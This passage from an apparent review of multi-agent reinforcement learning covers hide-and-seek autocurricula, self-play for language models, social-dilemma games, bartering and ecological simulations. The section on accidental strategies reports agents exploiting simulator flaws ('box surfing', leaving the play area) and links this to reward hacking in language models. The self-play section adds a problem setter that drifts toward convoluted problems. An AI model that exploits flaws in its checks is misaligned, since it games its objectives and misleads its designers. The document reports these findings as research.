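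In *PufferLib 2.0*, Suarez (2025) reports a training run of 640 billion steps in Neural MMO 3, a version that supports hundreds to thousands of agents. The run took 3 days and 8 hours on six consumer graphics cards and covered the equivalent of about 12,000 years of play. In 2021, a billion steps had taken a few days on one card. At the new speed, researchers could repeat the population experiments many times, with and without resets, or with larger or smaller penalties for death.

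*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes changing the reward instead. Inclusive fitness is the biological idea that an animal's genes benefit from its relatives' success as well as its own. The paper suggests rewarding Neural MMO agents on this basis to see whether it leads to an autocurriculum of increasingly complex social strategies. So far the researchers have tried such rewards only in simple matrix games played on networks. In Neural MMO, agents would keep moving in and out of contact with their relatives and would have to discover useful ways of helping them.

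## Competition in short games and the hide-and-seek agents

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a world that resets after every game. Anything the agents build lasts at most a few hundred steps, whereas the worlds of AgarCL and Neural MMO continue after an agent dies. The hide-and-seek agents still learned to build shelters, use ramps as tools and put the ramps out of their opponents' reach.

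### The rules of the game

Each game is a 240-step episode in a simulated arena with realistic physics. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab an object in front of it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

For the first 40 percent of the game, the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything. After this preparation phase, the hiders get one point at each step if all of them are out of sight, and lose one point if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points for straying too far outside the play area. Nothing else affects their reward, so they earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

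The agents do not die, but they can lose points. Over the 144 scored steps, a team that stays hidden earns 144 points and a team in constant view loses 144, so a good shelter can improve a team's score by up to 288 points before discounting. The discount factor is 0.998, so at the first step the last reward of a game still counts for about 62 percent of its full value. This gives the agents reason to plan for the whole game.

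Building a shelter is worthwhile only if its effects last. A hider earns nothing while it moves and locks boxes, and benefits later, when the seekers start to search. This requires the world to persist for a while, but 240 steps is long enough.

### Six strategies

The agents went through six stages, each a response to what the other team had just learned.

| Games played | New strategy | New problem for the other team |
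|---|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Hiders need better cover |
| About 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together, or against walls, to make a fort | Seekers can't get in by chasing |
| About 100 million | Seekers push a ramp up to the fort and jump in | A fort is unsafe while a ramp is free |
| About 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | Seekers can't bring a ramp to the fort |
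| About 380 million | Seekers take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort | Any unlocked box is a threat |
| Later | Hiders lock all the spare boxes before building | Seekers have nothing left to move |

The timings are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues put the fourth stage at 132 million games, or 34 hours of training. They had expected that stage to be the last.

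The rules, the rewards and the kinds of object stayed the same throughout. Ramps were of little use to seekers until hiders began to build forts. Once seekers began to use ramps, it became worthwhile for hiders to move them away. As each team learned, it changed which behaviours were worth learning for the other. An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another in this way, without a designer deciding what comes next.

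The hiders' average reward kept falling even after the sixth strategy appeared, probably because a lone hider or a team of two often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

### Autocurricula and self-play

The term comes from a manifesto published earlier the same year, *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). The manifesto starts with someone playing Go alone, placing black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best plan is to line the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones produces a game that has occupied people for millennia.

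Leibo and colleagues wanted to solve what they call the "problem problem", which is that researchers have to keep building new environments by hand because agents exhaust the old ones. They suggest that evolution avoided this because each species is part of other species' environments. An agent with changing rivals also explores without a special incentive, because it does what seems best and has to try something else when that stops working.

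Such rivals usually come from self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way in the 1990s, as AlphaZero did later. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so it is rarely too easy or too hard to beat. In Baker and colleagues' version, hiders and seekers shared one set of weights. Agents with separate weights also went through all six stages, but needed more experience.

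Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies without making progress. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns to beat rock with paper soon faces scissors, and then needs rock again. Even in a richer game, an agent may forget how to beat an old strategy, which then becomes effective again. Successful systems therefore usually train against varied past opponents as well as the latest one. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escape such cycles through their long cultural memory.

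In hide-and-seek, only what the agents had learned carried over from one game to the next, but their strategies built on earlier ones instead of cycling. In the sixth stage, hiders still built forts and locked the ramps, and they also locked the boxes.

### What the sequence depended on

Competition did not always produce these strategies. The training program normally adjusted the weights using batches of 64,000 short stretches of play. With batches of 32,000, the agents needed only slightly more games to reach ramp defence, but with 16,000 or 8,000 they did not reach it. Baker and colleagues say these runs never converged. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, says more cautiously that the runs did not reach that stage within their allotted episodes, so longer training might have helped.

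During training, the value estimates also used information about objects and agents that the players could not see. Without this information, agents trained with the same amount of computation did not progress beyond using ramps.

Less varied worlds produced fewer stages, though all six still appeared with one hider, one seeker and seven boxes of fixed shape, as long as the walls and starting positions were random. Without walls, four stages appeared with the full range of team sizes and boxes, but only two with a single hider and seeker. In that last case, the hider ran away and used a box as a moving shield.

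Baker and colleagues treat this as evidence that randomness helps agents discover tools. But walls are also useful building material, so removing them takes away opportunities as well as variety. A simpler version of the game supports this reading. It had two boxes, a ramp and a room in a fixed position with one or two doors, and it still produced four stages. The hiders blocked the doors with the boxes, and because nobody could lock the ramp, they pulled it into the room with them. A world with little variety was enough to produce these stages when it had an obvious place to build. This fits the view of Suarez and colleagues that competition magnifies what a world already offers.

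### Curiosity as an alternative

Competition is one way to get complex behaviour without rewarding it directly. Another is intrinsic motivation, in which an agent earns rewards for finding something new or for learning, whether or not this helps with a task. Baker and colleagues tested a simple version that counts how often the agent has been in each state. A state visited N times earns a bonus of

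0.1 / √N

so a first visit is worth ten times as much as the hundredth.

The results depended on what counted as a state. When it included only the positions of the boxes, the agent moved around a lot and pushed boxes to new places. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agent moved the boxes much less. This is probably because almost every moment is new when described in such detail, so the agent can collect bonuses without doing anything interesting. RND, the novelty bonus Co-Reyes and colleagues tried in their factory world, did only slightly better with the full set of observations.

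Baker and colleagues conclude that competition may scale better to complex worlds, because nobody has to select the interesting features by hand. Their comparison somewhat favours competition, since they measured behaviour by how far agents and objects moved and judged the rest by eye. The hide-and-seek designers also gave their agents considerable guidance. Rewarding agents for staying out of sight, in an arena full of movable objects that block the view, already encourages them to build shelters.

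### Skills that stayed in the game

Baker and colleagues tested whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything general by training them further on five new tasks in similar surroundings. For comparison, they also trained new agents from scratch on the same tasks and gave further training to agents that had learned through the counting bonus.

| Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
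| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes after they disappear behind walls | Slightly worse than the agents trained with the counting bonus |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as training from scratch, but slower to reach it |

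The last result is striking because these agents had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues call the differences "not drastic". They suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the game for further training to reuse them, and that the gains came mostly from better representations of what the agents saw.

The researchers also tested agents from each of the six stages. Performance on finding a box and returning improved steadily, and was 20 percent better at the sixth stage than at the first. Skill at handling objects showed no such trend, and agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. The ability to count hidden boxes was strongest in the first stage and then disappeared.

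The agents did cope with modest changes to the game itself. Their performance declined only gradually with up to six hiders or four ramps, both more than they had seen in training. So an autocurriculum can produce impressive behaviour in its own world without much general skill. A more varied world, where agents needed the same skill in several settings, might have led to more general skill, but this experiment did not test that.

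### Strategies the simulator allowed by accident

The fifth strategy, which Baker and colleagues call box surfing, would not work in a real room. It works in this simulator because an agent can push itself along even when it is not on the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grabs it can move the box by pushing itself forwards. The designers had not intended this, and OpenAI says it did not know the environment supported some of the strategies.

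Agents found other flaws. Some hiders left the play area, shielding themselves with boxes, and others exploited inaccuracies in the physics. To the agent, a ramp meant for climbing is no different from a box that happens to move when its rider pushes, because both change the reward and the learning algorithm has no information about what the designers intended. The same problem, called reward hacking, occurs when language models learn from automatically checked tasks.

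Without the simulator flaw that made box surfing possible, the seekers might never have got past the locked ramps, and the sequence could have stopped at four stages instead of six. The last two stages, which are among the most surprising, are therefore evidence about a mistake in the simulator as well as about competition. Still, animals and people also survive by using things in ways that nobody designed. A seeker that discovers a flaw and a hider that learns to guard against it have both adapted, even if neither has learned anything useful outside the simulator.

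Some surprising strategies came from the game's rules rather than from flaws in the physics. In one variant, seekers earned points by eating food and hiders lost the same number. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the rules stopped the seekers from moving, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This was a much easier way to protect the food.

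### Why the sequence ended

Baker and colleagues describe the range of strategies in their game as inherently bounded, and think it unlikely that more than six would appear. Once the hiders have locked every ramp and spare box, the seekers have no objects left to use. Go also has simple rules and a fixed board, but it has so many worthwhile strategies that self-play can keep finding new ones for much longer.

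Adding another goal did not extend the sequence. In a version with food in the centre of the arena, hiders learned to build their forts around it, but Baker and colleagues report only four stages. In another version, food vanished when a hider ate it and reappeared elsewhere in a central square, so hiders needed a fort covering the whole square. They learned to build one after 15 billion steps of training when the square's sides were a sixth of the arena's width, and after 45 billion when they were a fifth. At a quarter, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. A sequence can therefore end even when a better strategy exists, if the next step is too hard to discover.

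Removing the resets would not obviously help either. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so hiders who had locked everything could leave it locked forever, and the seekers would have little chance of earning any reward or learning how to respond. A reset frees all the objects and gives the seekers another try, so resets may help keep the competition going in this game.

### Self-play with language models

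Problems with checkable answers take effort to write, so researchers have turned to self-play to train language models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had models play three short text games: noughts and crosses, simplified poker, and a negotiation game. One model played both sides and was rewarded only for the final result.

After 400 rounds of training, the average score of a model with 4 billion parameters on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent, although none of the training games contained problems from these tests. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the score to 39.7 percent, so learning from expert games could account for about half of the gain. Skills still transferred much better than in hide-and-seek. One reason may be that a language model reasons in words during a game, and habits such as working through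 each case separately are also useful in mathematics.

Fixed opponents were less useful than self-play. A model training against one of Google's Gemini models went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 percent, but its progress levelled off once it had found weaknesses to exploit. The self-play model kept winning between 50 and 53 percent of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign that the challenge grew as the model improved. Two players that had stopped learning would also split their games evenly, so the reasoning scores are better evidence of progress.

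Agents will eventually exhaust the strategies in three small games, as they did in hide-and-seek. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore used language models to write 26 more games and hundreds of variants. A second model wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game where the two versions gave different results. On thirteen reasoning tests, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 45.5 to 62.5 percent by imitating a larger model's play, and then to 64.9 percent through its own self-play. Imitation again produced most of the improvement. With the same amount of training text from only the three original games, imitation reached 60.6 percent, so the extra games added a modest 1.9 points.

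In another kind of self-play, one model sets problems and another solves them. The setter usually gets more reward for problems the solver finds difficult but not impossible. Unlike a seeker, it can change the task, which gives it an easy way to cheat. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained such a pair on mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In long runs, the setter began to produce long, convoluted statements, over 80 percent of which ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". The solver could learn to prove these, but they were less useful for the problems the researchers wanted solved.

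To fix this, they added a third model, the Guide, which scores each problem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved one. With the Guide, a 7-billion-parameter solver kept improving over 200 rounds and solved more of about 3,300 target problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. The comparison is uneven because the larger model had four attempts at each problem, while the smaller one trained on the same problems through millions of attempts. The Guide itself helped modestly. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually reach 67.1 percent with it and 65.5 percent without it. The solver did worse than in either case when the setter never learned, because it soon mastered everything the setter could produce.

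Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, found that training could fail for an even simpler reason, the lack of a filter on the setter's proposals. Their setter wrote short computer programs, and the solver had to predict what each one would print. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran properly and printed the same thing on two runs, the solver's accuracy rose from about 14 percent to around 70 percent. Without the filter, it fell to almost zero, whichever rewards they used. Even the stable runs eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the setter's proposals were usable, and the solver had little left to learn from the old ones.

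Other work reports similar limits. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) ran one method for six rounds and found little improvement after the third. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes setters that vary their problems within a round but return to the same kinds in later rounds, much like the cycles in rock-paper-scissors. More encouragingly, *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model roughly doubled its accuracy on a fresh exam while its stock of verified problems kept growing. In an earlier run, much of the gain had come from the model getting used to how the researchers tested it.

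The clearest case of continuing progress so far comes from very small models. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started with two untrained networks of fewer than 25 million parameters. The first writes programs in a language that can express any computation, and the second learns to predict their output. Cowsik and colleagues reward the first network for programs that push the second further in directions where it has recently been learning. Rewarding difficulty would have failed, because random output is as hard to predict as possible and the second network can learn nothing from it. The method combines self-play with an old idea from intrinsic motivation, rewarding learning progress instead of novelty.

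The second network's predictions of real text, images and music improved steadily with more computing power, although it never trained on any of them. Programs from later in the run were better training material than earlier ones. When Cowsik and colleagues instead drew programs at random from the same language, progress was much slower. The range of possible tasks was just as large, but nothing adapted the tasks to what the learner was ready to learn.

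## Scarcity, shared rewards and conflict in the Gathering and Wolfpack games

The hide-and-seek rules made the two teams opponents, because the seekers lost every point the hiders gained. In many other situations, two agents can do well together, but each is tempted to gain at the other's expense. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues built two games of this kind. They varied how scarce the rewards were, how much an agent lost in a fight and how much it gained by working with a partner.

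### The payoffs of a social dilemma

Researchers usually study such situations with matrix games, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the first player's payoff.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | R | S |
| First player defects | T | P |

The game is a social dilemma if its payoffs meet four conditions:

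- R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S, so cooperating with a cooperator is better than cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S, so the players can't do as well by taking turns to exploit each other.
- T > R (greed), P > S (fear), or both, so a player has some reason to defect.

The three classic dilemmas differ in that last condition.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect |
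|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear |

In a simulated world, cooperating or defecting usually takes many actions, often over hundreds of steps, and an agent has to learn how to do either. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels "cooperative" and "defecting" to whole policies. They call a game a sequential social dilemma if the payoffs of these policies meet the same four conditions.

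### Fighting over apples

In Gathering, two agents collect apples for one point each. An apple grows back a fixed number of steps after an agent takes it. Agents can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits put the other agent out of play for a fixed time. Hits don't add or subtract points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself. Each game resets after 1,000 steps.

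The agents learned separately for 40 million steps using DQN, the value-estimating algorithm also used in the AgarCL experiments. By default, each agent had a small network with two layers of 32 units and a discount factor of 0.99. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both agents were in play.

Agents became highly aggressive and fired more often when apples were slow to return or a hit agent stayed out for a long time. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the rate of firing changed with further training, it almost always rose.

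The length of the absence determines the stakes of being hit. With γ at 0.99, an agent that misses 25 steps and then carries on as before loses about 22 percent of its expected return, and one that misses 100 steps loses about 63 percent. A longer absence also gives the attacker more time alone with the apples, and the agents fought more when absences were longer. The experiment can't separate the effect of the victim's loss from that of the attacker's gain, since one setting controls both.

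*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) says the 2017 work showed that independent agents converge to defection. This overstates the Gathering result, which depended on the supply of apples and how long tagged players were removed from the game.

### Recovering the matrix from trained policies

To find out whether Gathering was really a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues estimated its payoffs in four steps:

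1. They trained some agents with plentiful apples and short absences, and called these cooperators. They trained others with scarce apples and long absences, and called these defectors.
2. They sampled policies from both groups and matched them in every combination for one game.
3. They entered each agent's reward in the matching cell of the matrix.
4. They repeated this with new samples until the averages settled.

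In an invented example, two cooperators collect 300 apples each, and two defectors collect 200 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector collects 400 and the cooperator 100. Then R is 300, P is 200, T is 400 and S is 100, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Leibo and colleagues repeated the procedure for each combination of apple supply and how long a knocked-out player stayed out of the game. Some combinations produced no dilemma, but most of the rest produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two defectors did better than a cooperator facing a defector because they took turns knocking each other out, which gave each some time alone with the apples. The cooperators and defectors had trained in different worlds, so some of the difference in their payoffs may come from how well they foraged.

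### Wolfpack and the effect of a larger network

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are that close. The larger reward reflects the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one.

The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the set distance was greater. They learned two ways to do this, either meeting before going after the prey or having one wolf find it and wait for the other. Depending on the settings, the recovered matrix could be any of the three classic dilemmas.

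Leibo and colleagues then kept the games the same and changed the learner.

| Change to the learner | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More aggression | More lone hunting |
| Training on a larger store of recent experience (1 million steps instead of 100,000) | Less aggression | Less lone hunting |
| Larger network | More aggression | Less lone hunting |

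In Gathering, firing at a rival takes time now and brings a benefit later, which probably explains why far-sighted agents fired more often. They did not do so when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, because removing a rival then brought no benefit.

Larger networks made agents less cooperative in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone. In both games, agents with larger networks used the harder behaviour more often. A payoff matrix can't predict this difference, since both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. A larger network therefore doesn't reliably make agents more or less cooperative.

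### A shared resource that can collapse

Apples in Gathering always grow back. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), regrowth instead depends on how many apples remain nearby.

| Apples left within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never |
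| 1 or 2 | 1 percent | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5 percent | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10 percent | 10 steps |

A stripped patch stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. This is very close to the example of the berry bush that recovers sooner if the animal leaves a few berries. A single agent learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. Such restraint is useful only if the game lasts long enough for the agent to benefit, and 1,000 steps was enough. Perolat and colleagues did not train agents in games too short for restraint to help, so they didn't test whether persistence was the cause.

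In a group, an agent that spares an apple usually loses it to someone else. The agents went through three phases:

- For about the first 900 games, they were poor harvesters and apples stayed plentiful.
- They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.
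- From about game 1,500, harvests recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original level.

The recovery came from fighting. These agents could fire a beam that removed anyone it hit for 25 steps. They first used it when apples were very scarce, then more and more widely. This left fewer agents harvesting at any moment, so the apples had time to grow back. Agents without the beam often used up the apples before the game ended.

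Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to only one agent out of twelve. That agent guarded a small territory, kept it well stocked and collected more apples than the others, who depleted the rest of the map. Agents seem to have held back only when they had a long enough future and some assurance that they would get the later apples themselves.

Territories also produced inequality. When every agent had a beam and the map had regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. If one region was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up. This advantage disappeared when the regions had several entrances or no walls.

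Late in training, an agent did better with a policy that used the beam, no matter how many others used it. But the group's average reward was highest when seven agents did not use it.

### Bartering in the Fruit Market

Scarcity led to fighting in these games partly because the agents had few other options. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) let their agents trade but not attack or steal.

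Their game, Fruit Market, also resets every 1,000 steps. Sixteen agents learn with separate networks, and ten of them play in each game. Half are Apple Farmers, who pick apples immediately but need 20 attempts on average to pick a banana. They earn 8 points for eating a banana and 1 for an apple. Banana Farmers have the opposite skills and tastes. Agents lose a little reward when they move, and an agent that hasn't eaten for 30 steps loses a point per step until it eats.

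An agent can advertise an offer such as two apples for three bananas, with at most three of each fruit. If two agents within four tiles of each other make compatible offers, the game swaps the fruit automatically. Trading is worthwhile at any allowed exchange rate, so the rules don't fix the rate. Even an Apple Farmer who gives three apples for one banana gets 8 points instead of 3.

When apple and banana trees were equally common, the agents settled on swapping three apples for three bananas. When Johanson and colleagues doubled the number of apple trees, the usual trade became three apples for two bananas. Across a wide range of tree numbers, the more common fruit became worth less in trade, as economic theory predicts.

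The effects of changing how much the agents wanted apples fitted the theory less well. Making apples more rewarding for Banana Farmers raised neither the price of apples nor the number produced, although the farmers should have competed for apples and bid up the price.

Johanson and colleagues then divided the map into an apple-rich region, a mixed region and a banana-rich region:

- When agents could walk freely between regions, one price prevailed everywhere.
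- Thin walls blocked movement but allowed trade, and apples became cheaper on the apple side and dearer on the banana side.
- Thick walls also blocked trade, and prices went to the limits. Apple-side agents gave three apples for one banana, and banana-side agents gave three bananas for one apple.

With thin walls, agents in the middle could buy on one side and sell on the other, but they mostly farmed. When Johanson and colleagues cut the number of trees in the middle region to a quarter, five of the eight agents there became part-time merchants. At the most common prices, a merchant could buy six apples for two bananas on one side and sell them for nine bananas on the other. The middle agents' average reward fell by about 46%, from 1,797 to 973 points per game, though their region had lost 75% of its trees.

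### What the trading results depend on

When Johanson and colleagues removed the hunger penalty from the standard game, the agents almost never traded and earned much less, even though agents trained with the penalty hardly ever went hungry. The penalty mattered early in training, when it gave agents a reason to carry spare fruit instead of eating everything at once. They needed that spare fruit to make a successful offer by chance.

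The hunger penalty determined whether the agents discovered trade, but trade also emerged without it, though more slowly, when each agent could pick only the fruit it was good at picking. This is a rare direct test of stakes, although hungry agents only lose points and never die. When Johanson and colleagues quadrupled the penalty for moving, trade largely disappeared.

Trade also depended on the learning algorithm. It emerged when the agents used V-MPO. When they used an older algorithm, A2C, trade didn't emerge, and half of the sixteen agents never did better than an agent that stands still and starves.

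The automatic swap was just as important. When Johanson and colleagues replaced offers with simpler actions, such as dropping fruit or giving it to a neighbour, the agents soon stopped using them, because an agent gains nothing by giving away fruit until another has learned to give something back. With the automatic swap, the agents learned when to trade and at what exchange rate, but they didn't have to learn to trust each other because the game guaranteed both sides of the exchange.

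### Unfamiliar partners

All these agents were tested only with others that had learned alongside them, so their cooperation might rely on habits that strangers don't share. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a set of tests to check this in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Agents train freely in a world, then enter the same world with partners they have never met. In some tests the strangers are the minority, and in others the trained agents are. A third kind of test fills the world with copies of one agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

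Leibo and colleagues compared selfish agents with prosocial ones, which received the group's average reward during training. In some games, both kinds did about equally well with familiar partners, but the prosocial agents did much worse with strangers. They had learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Overall, the selfish agents scored higher.

Clean Up was an exception. In this game, berries stop growing unless someone leaves them to clean a river, which benefits everyone. Only prosocial agents did significantly better than chance. Johanson and colleagues describe an experiment by McKee and colleagues in which human players also struggled, cooperating only when they could easily keep track of who had contributed. Ordinary selfish agents failed even with that information.

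*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection from about 85 tests to more than 250 and included a version of Fruit Market. A 2024 contest described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applied the same idea to language-model agents, which had to work out what counted as cooperation in unfamiliar situations.

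### Cooperation without shared rewards

Sharing rewards is easy in a simulation, but outside one, an agent can rarely observe the rewards others receive. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) therefore proposes that an agent learn what it finds rewarding, then use this to estimate how well others are doing from what happens to them.

*In Trust We Survive* (2026) keeps rewards selfish but changes how agents learn. It tests a trust-based learning rule in a harvesting game where agents earn points only for what they collect. Over 30 runs, agents with the rule clashed less over resources than agents without it. They also learned to back off when the environment showed signs of stress, so they earned good returns without exhausting the map's resources.

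In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained self-interested agents against a wide variety of partners, using networks that can adapt to a partner during a game without changing their weights. The agents learned to work out whom they were facing and respond accordingly, which led to cooperation through ordinary reinforcement learning. Selfish rewards alone therefore don't explain the failures of the earlier agents, which may also have resulted from training with too few kinds of partner and with networks that adapted poorly to them.

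But more capable learners don't always handle scarcity better. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied groups of AI agents that decide independently whether to use a shared resource of limited capacity. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning and a mix of different models made dangerous overloads more common, while the risk fell when agents formed tribes. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents spend energy to do jobs that earn more of it. When the number of jobs was halved, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but three small models lasted to the end, and two of those became more efficient in the cooperative version.

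## Evolution without a reward function in large ecological worlds

In the apple and fruit games, a designer still decided what earned points. Artificial life worlds such as Tierra and Polyworld ran without designer-chosen rewards in the 1990s. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach on modern hardware, with more than 60,000 agents alive at once in the largest runs. Each agent has its own neural network and needs water, energy and biomass, but nothing scores its behaviour. A policy spreads if the agents that carry it reproduce, and it disappears when the last of them dies.

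Stakes and persistence are therefore the whole selection mechanism. Without rewards, the stakes can't be measured as lost return, and the nearest equivalent is the number of future descendants an agent would lose by dying now.

### A game with no score

Researchers usually model a group of reward-driven learners as a stochastic game. This specifies the agents, the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state and a reward for each agent. Bejjani and colleagues replace the reward with a population function, which lists the agents alive in each state and their parents, and call the result an ecological game. *DIRT*, by Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues, describes the simulator behind the experiments and defines a more general ecological game, in which a child can have any number of parents who contribute unequal shares of its genes.

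In the experiments, each agent has one parent. It starts life in the cell behind that parent, with a fixed amount of the parent's resources and a copy of the parent's network. The simulator adds a little random noise to each of the copy's roughly 22,000 weights, which then stay fixed for the agent's life.

At each step, the agent senses its age, its health, its stores and the resources in its own cell. Some agents also have a compass or can see the surrounding cells. The agent then rests, turns, moves forward, eats one of the three resources or tries to reproduce. In some experiments it can also attack.

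Every action uses a little water and energy. The water flows back downhill, while new energy slowly grows on any biomass lying on the ground. The total amount of biomass never changes. An agent needs a fixed amount of biomass for its body and has to gather extra before it can reproduce. If it runs short of a vital resource, its health falls quickly. Ageing also does more and more damage, so every agent eventually dies and drops its biomass where it stood.

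Death has greater consequences in an ecological game than in Neural MMO, where an agent's policy outlived it. Here, an agent's weights are lost when it dies unless it has left offspring.

### Biomass on the beach

The clearest results come from a map where dry land meets the sea. In one run on a 256 by 256 grid, the agents had no compass. Within 5,000 steps, all the agents that started on land had died for lack of water, while those in the sea multiplied. Some later wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died there. Each of these deaths moved biomass from the sea to the land. By step 50,000, the uneaten biomass on land had nearly doubled, and the population was shrinking because the sea no longer held enough biomass to support it. The last agent died around step 185,000.

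A run with compasses started similarly, but around step 150,000 some agents began to walk inland, eat and return to the water, a behavior Bejjani and colleagues call mining. By step 200,000 the miners had cleared the beach, and the population survived for the full 2 million steps.

The compass probably helped because it made a simple rule possible: head inland when carrying plenty of water and toward the sea when running low. An agent without memory can follow this rule, because it senses its own water store and its inherited weights can encode the direction of the sea. The rule would fail on a map with the sea on the other side.

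The table shows how many of the four runs in each condition led to mining or extinction. Bejjani and colleagues counted a run as mining if the biomass on land fell at least 10 percent below its peak.

| Map size | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
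| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Populations without a compass lasted longer on larger maps. They died out within 45,000 steps on the smallest map, but took between 280,000 and 1.1 million steps to die out on the 512 by 512 map. The four on the largest map were still alive when the runs stopped at 2 million steps, but might have died out if the runs had continued.

Mining did not guarantee survival either. On a map with a lake, two populations without a compass began mining within 75,000 steps and died out more than a million steps later.

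Persistence seems essential here, because the biomass on land built up over tens of thousands of steps. Resetting the world every few hundred steps would have spread the biomass out again and kept the sea well stocked. But none of the experiments included such resets, so they don't show whether agents would have learned to mine anyway.

### Why larger worlds did better

Four runs per condition is a small sample, so Bejjani and colleagues also compared two map sizes using 32 or 64 runs per condition. Populations on the 512 by 512 map died out at about 1/25 the rate of those on the 128 by 128 map and discovered mining at about six times the rate. A compass raised the discovery rate about 35-fold (95 percent confidence interval 14 to 89).

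Bejjani and colleagues then asked whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They ran 4 large, 16 medium and 64 small worlds, with the same total area and total number of starting agents in each group. Mining appeared in all 4 large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but did not appear reliably in the small ones. They conclude that scale changes the ecology itself.

A simpler explanation may be that a discovery anywhere in a large world can spread to the rest of it, whereas agents in each small world have to make the discovery themselves. Suppose agents in a small world have a 30 percent chance of discovering mining. Across sixteen such worlds, which together cover the area of one large world, the chance of at least one discovery is 99.7 percent. Much of the benefit of scale could therefore come from having more attempts and letting successful lineages migrate.

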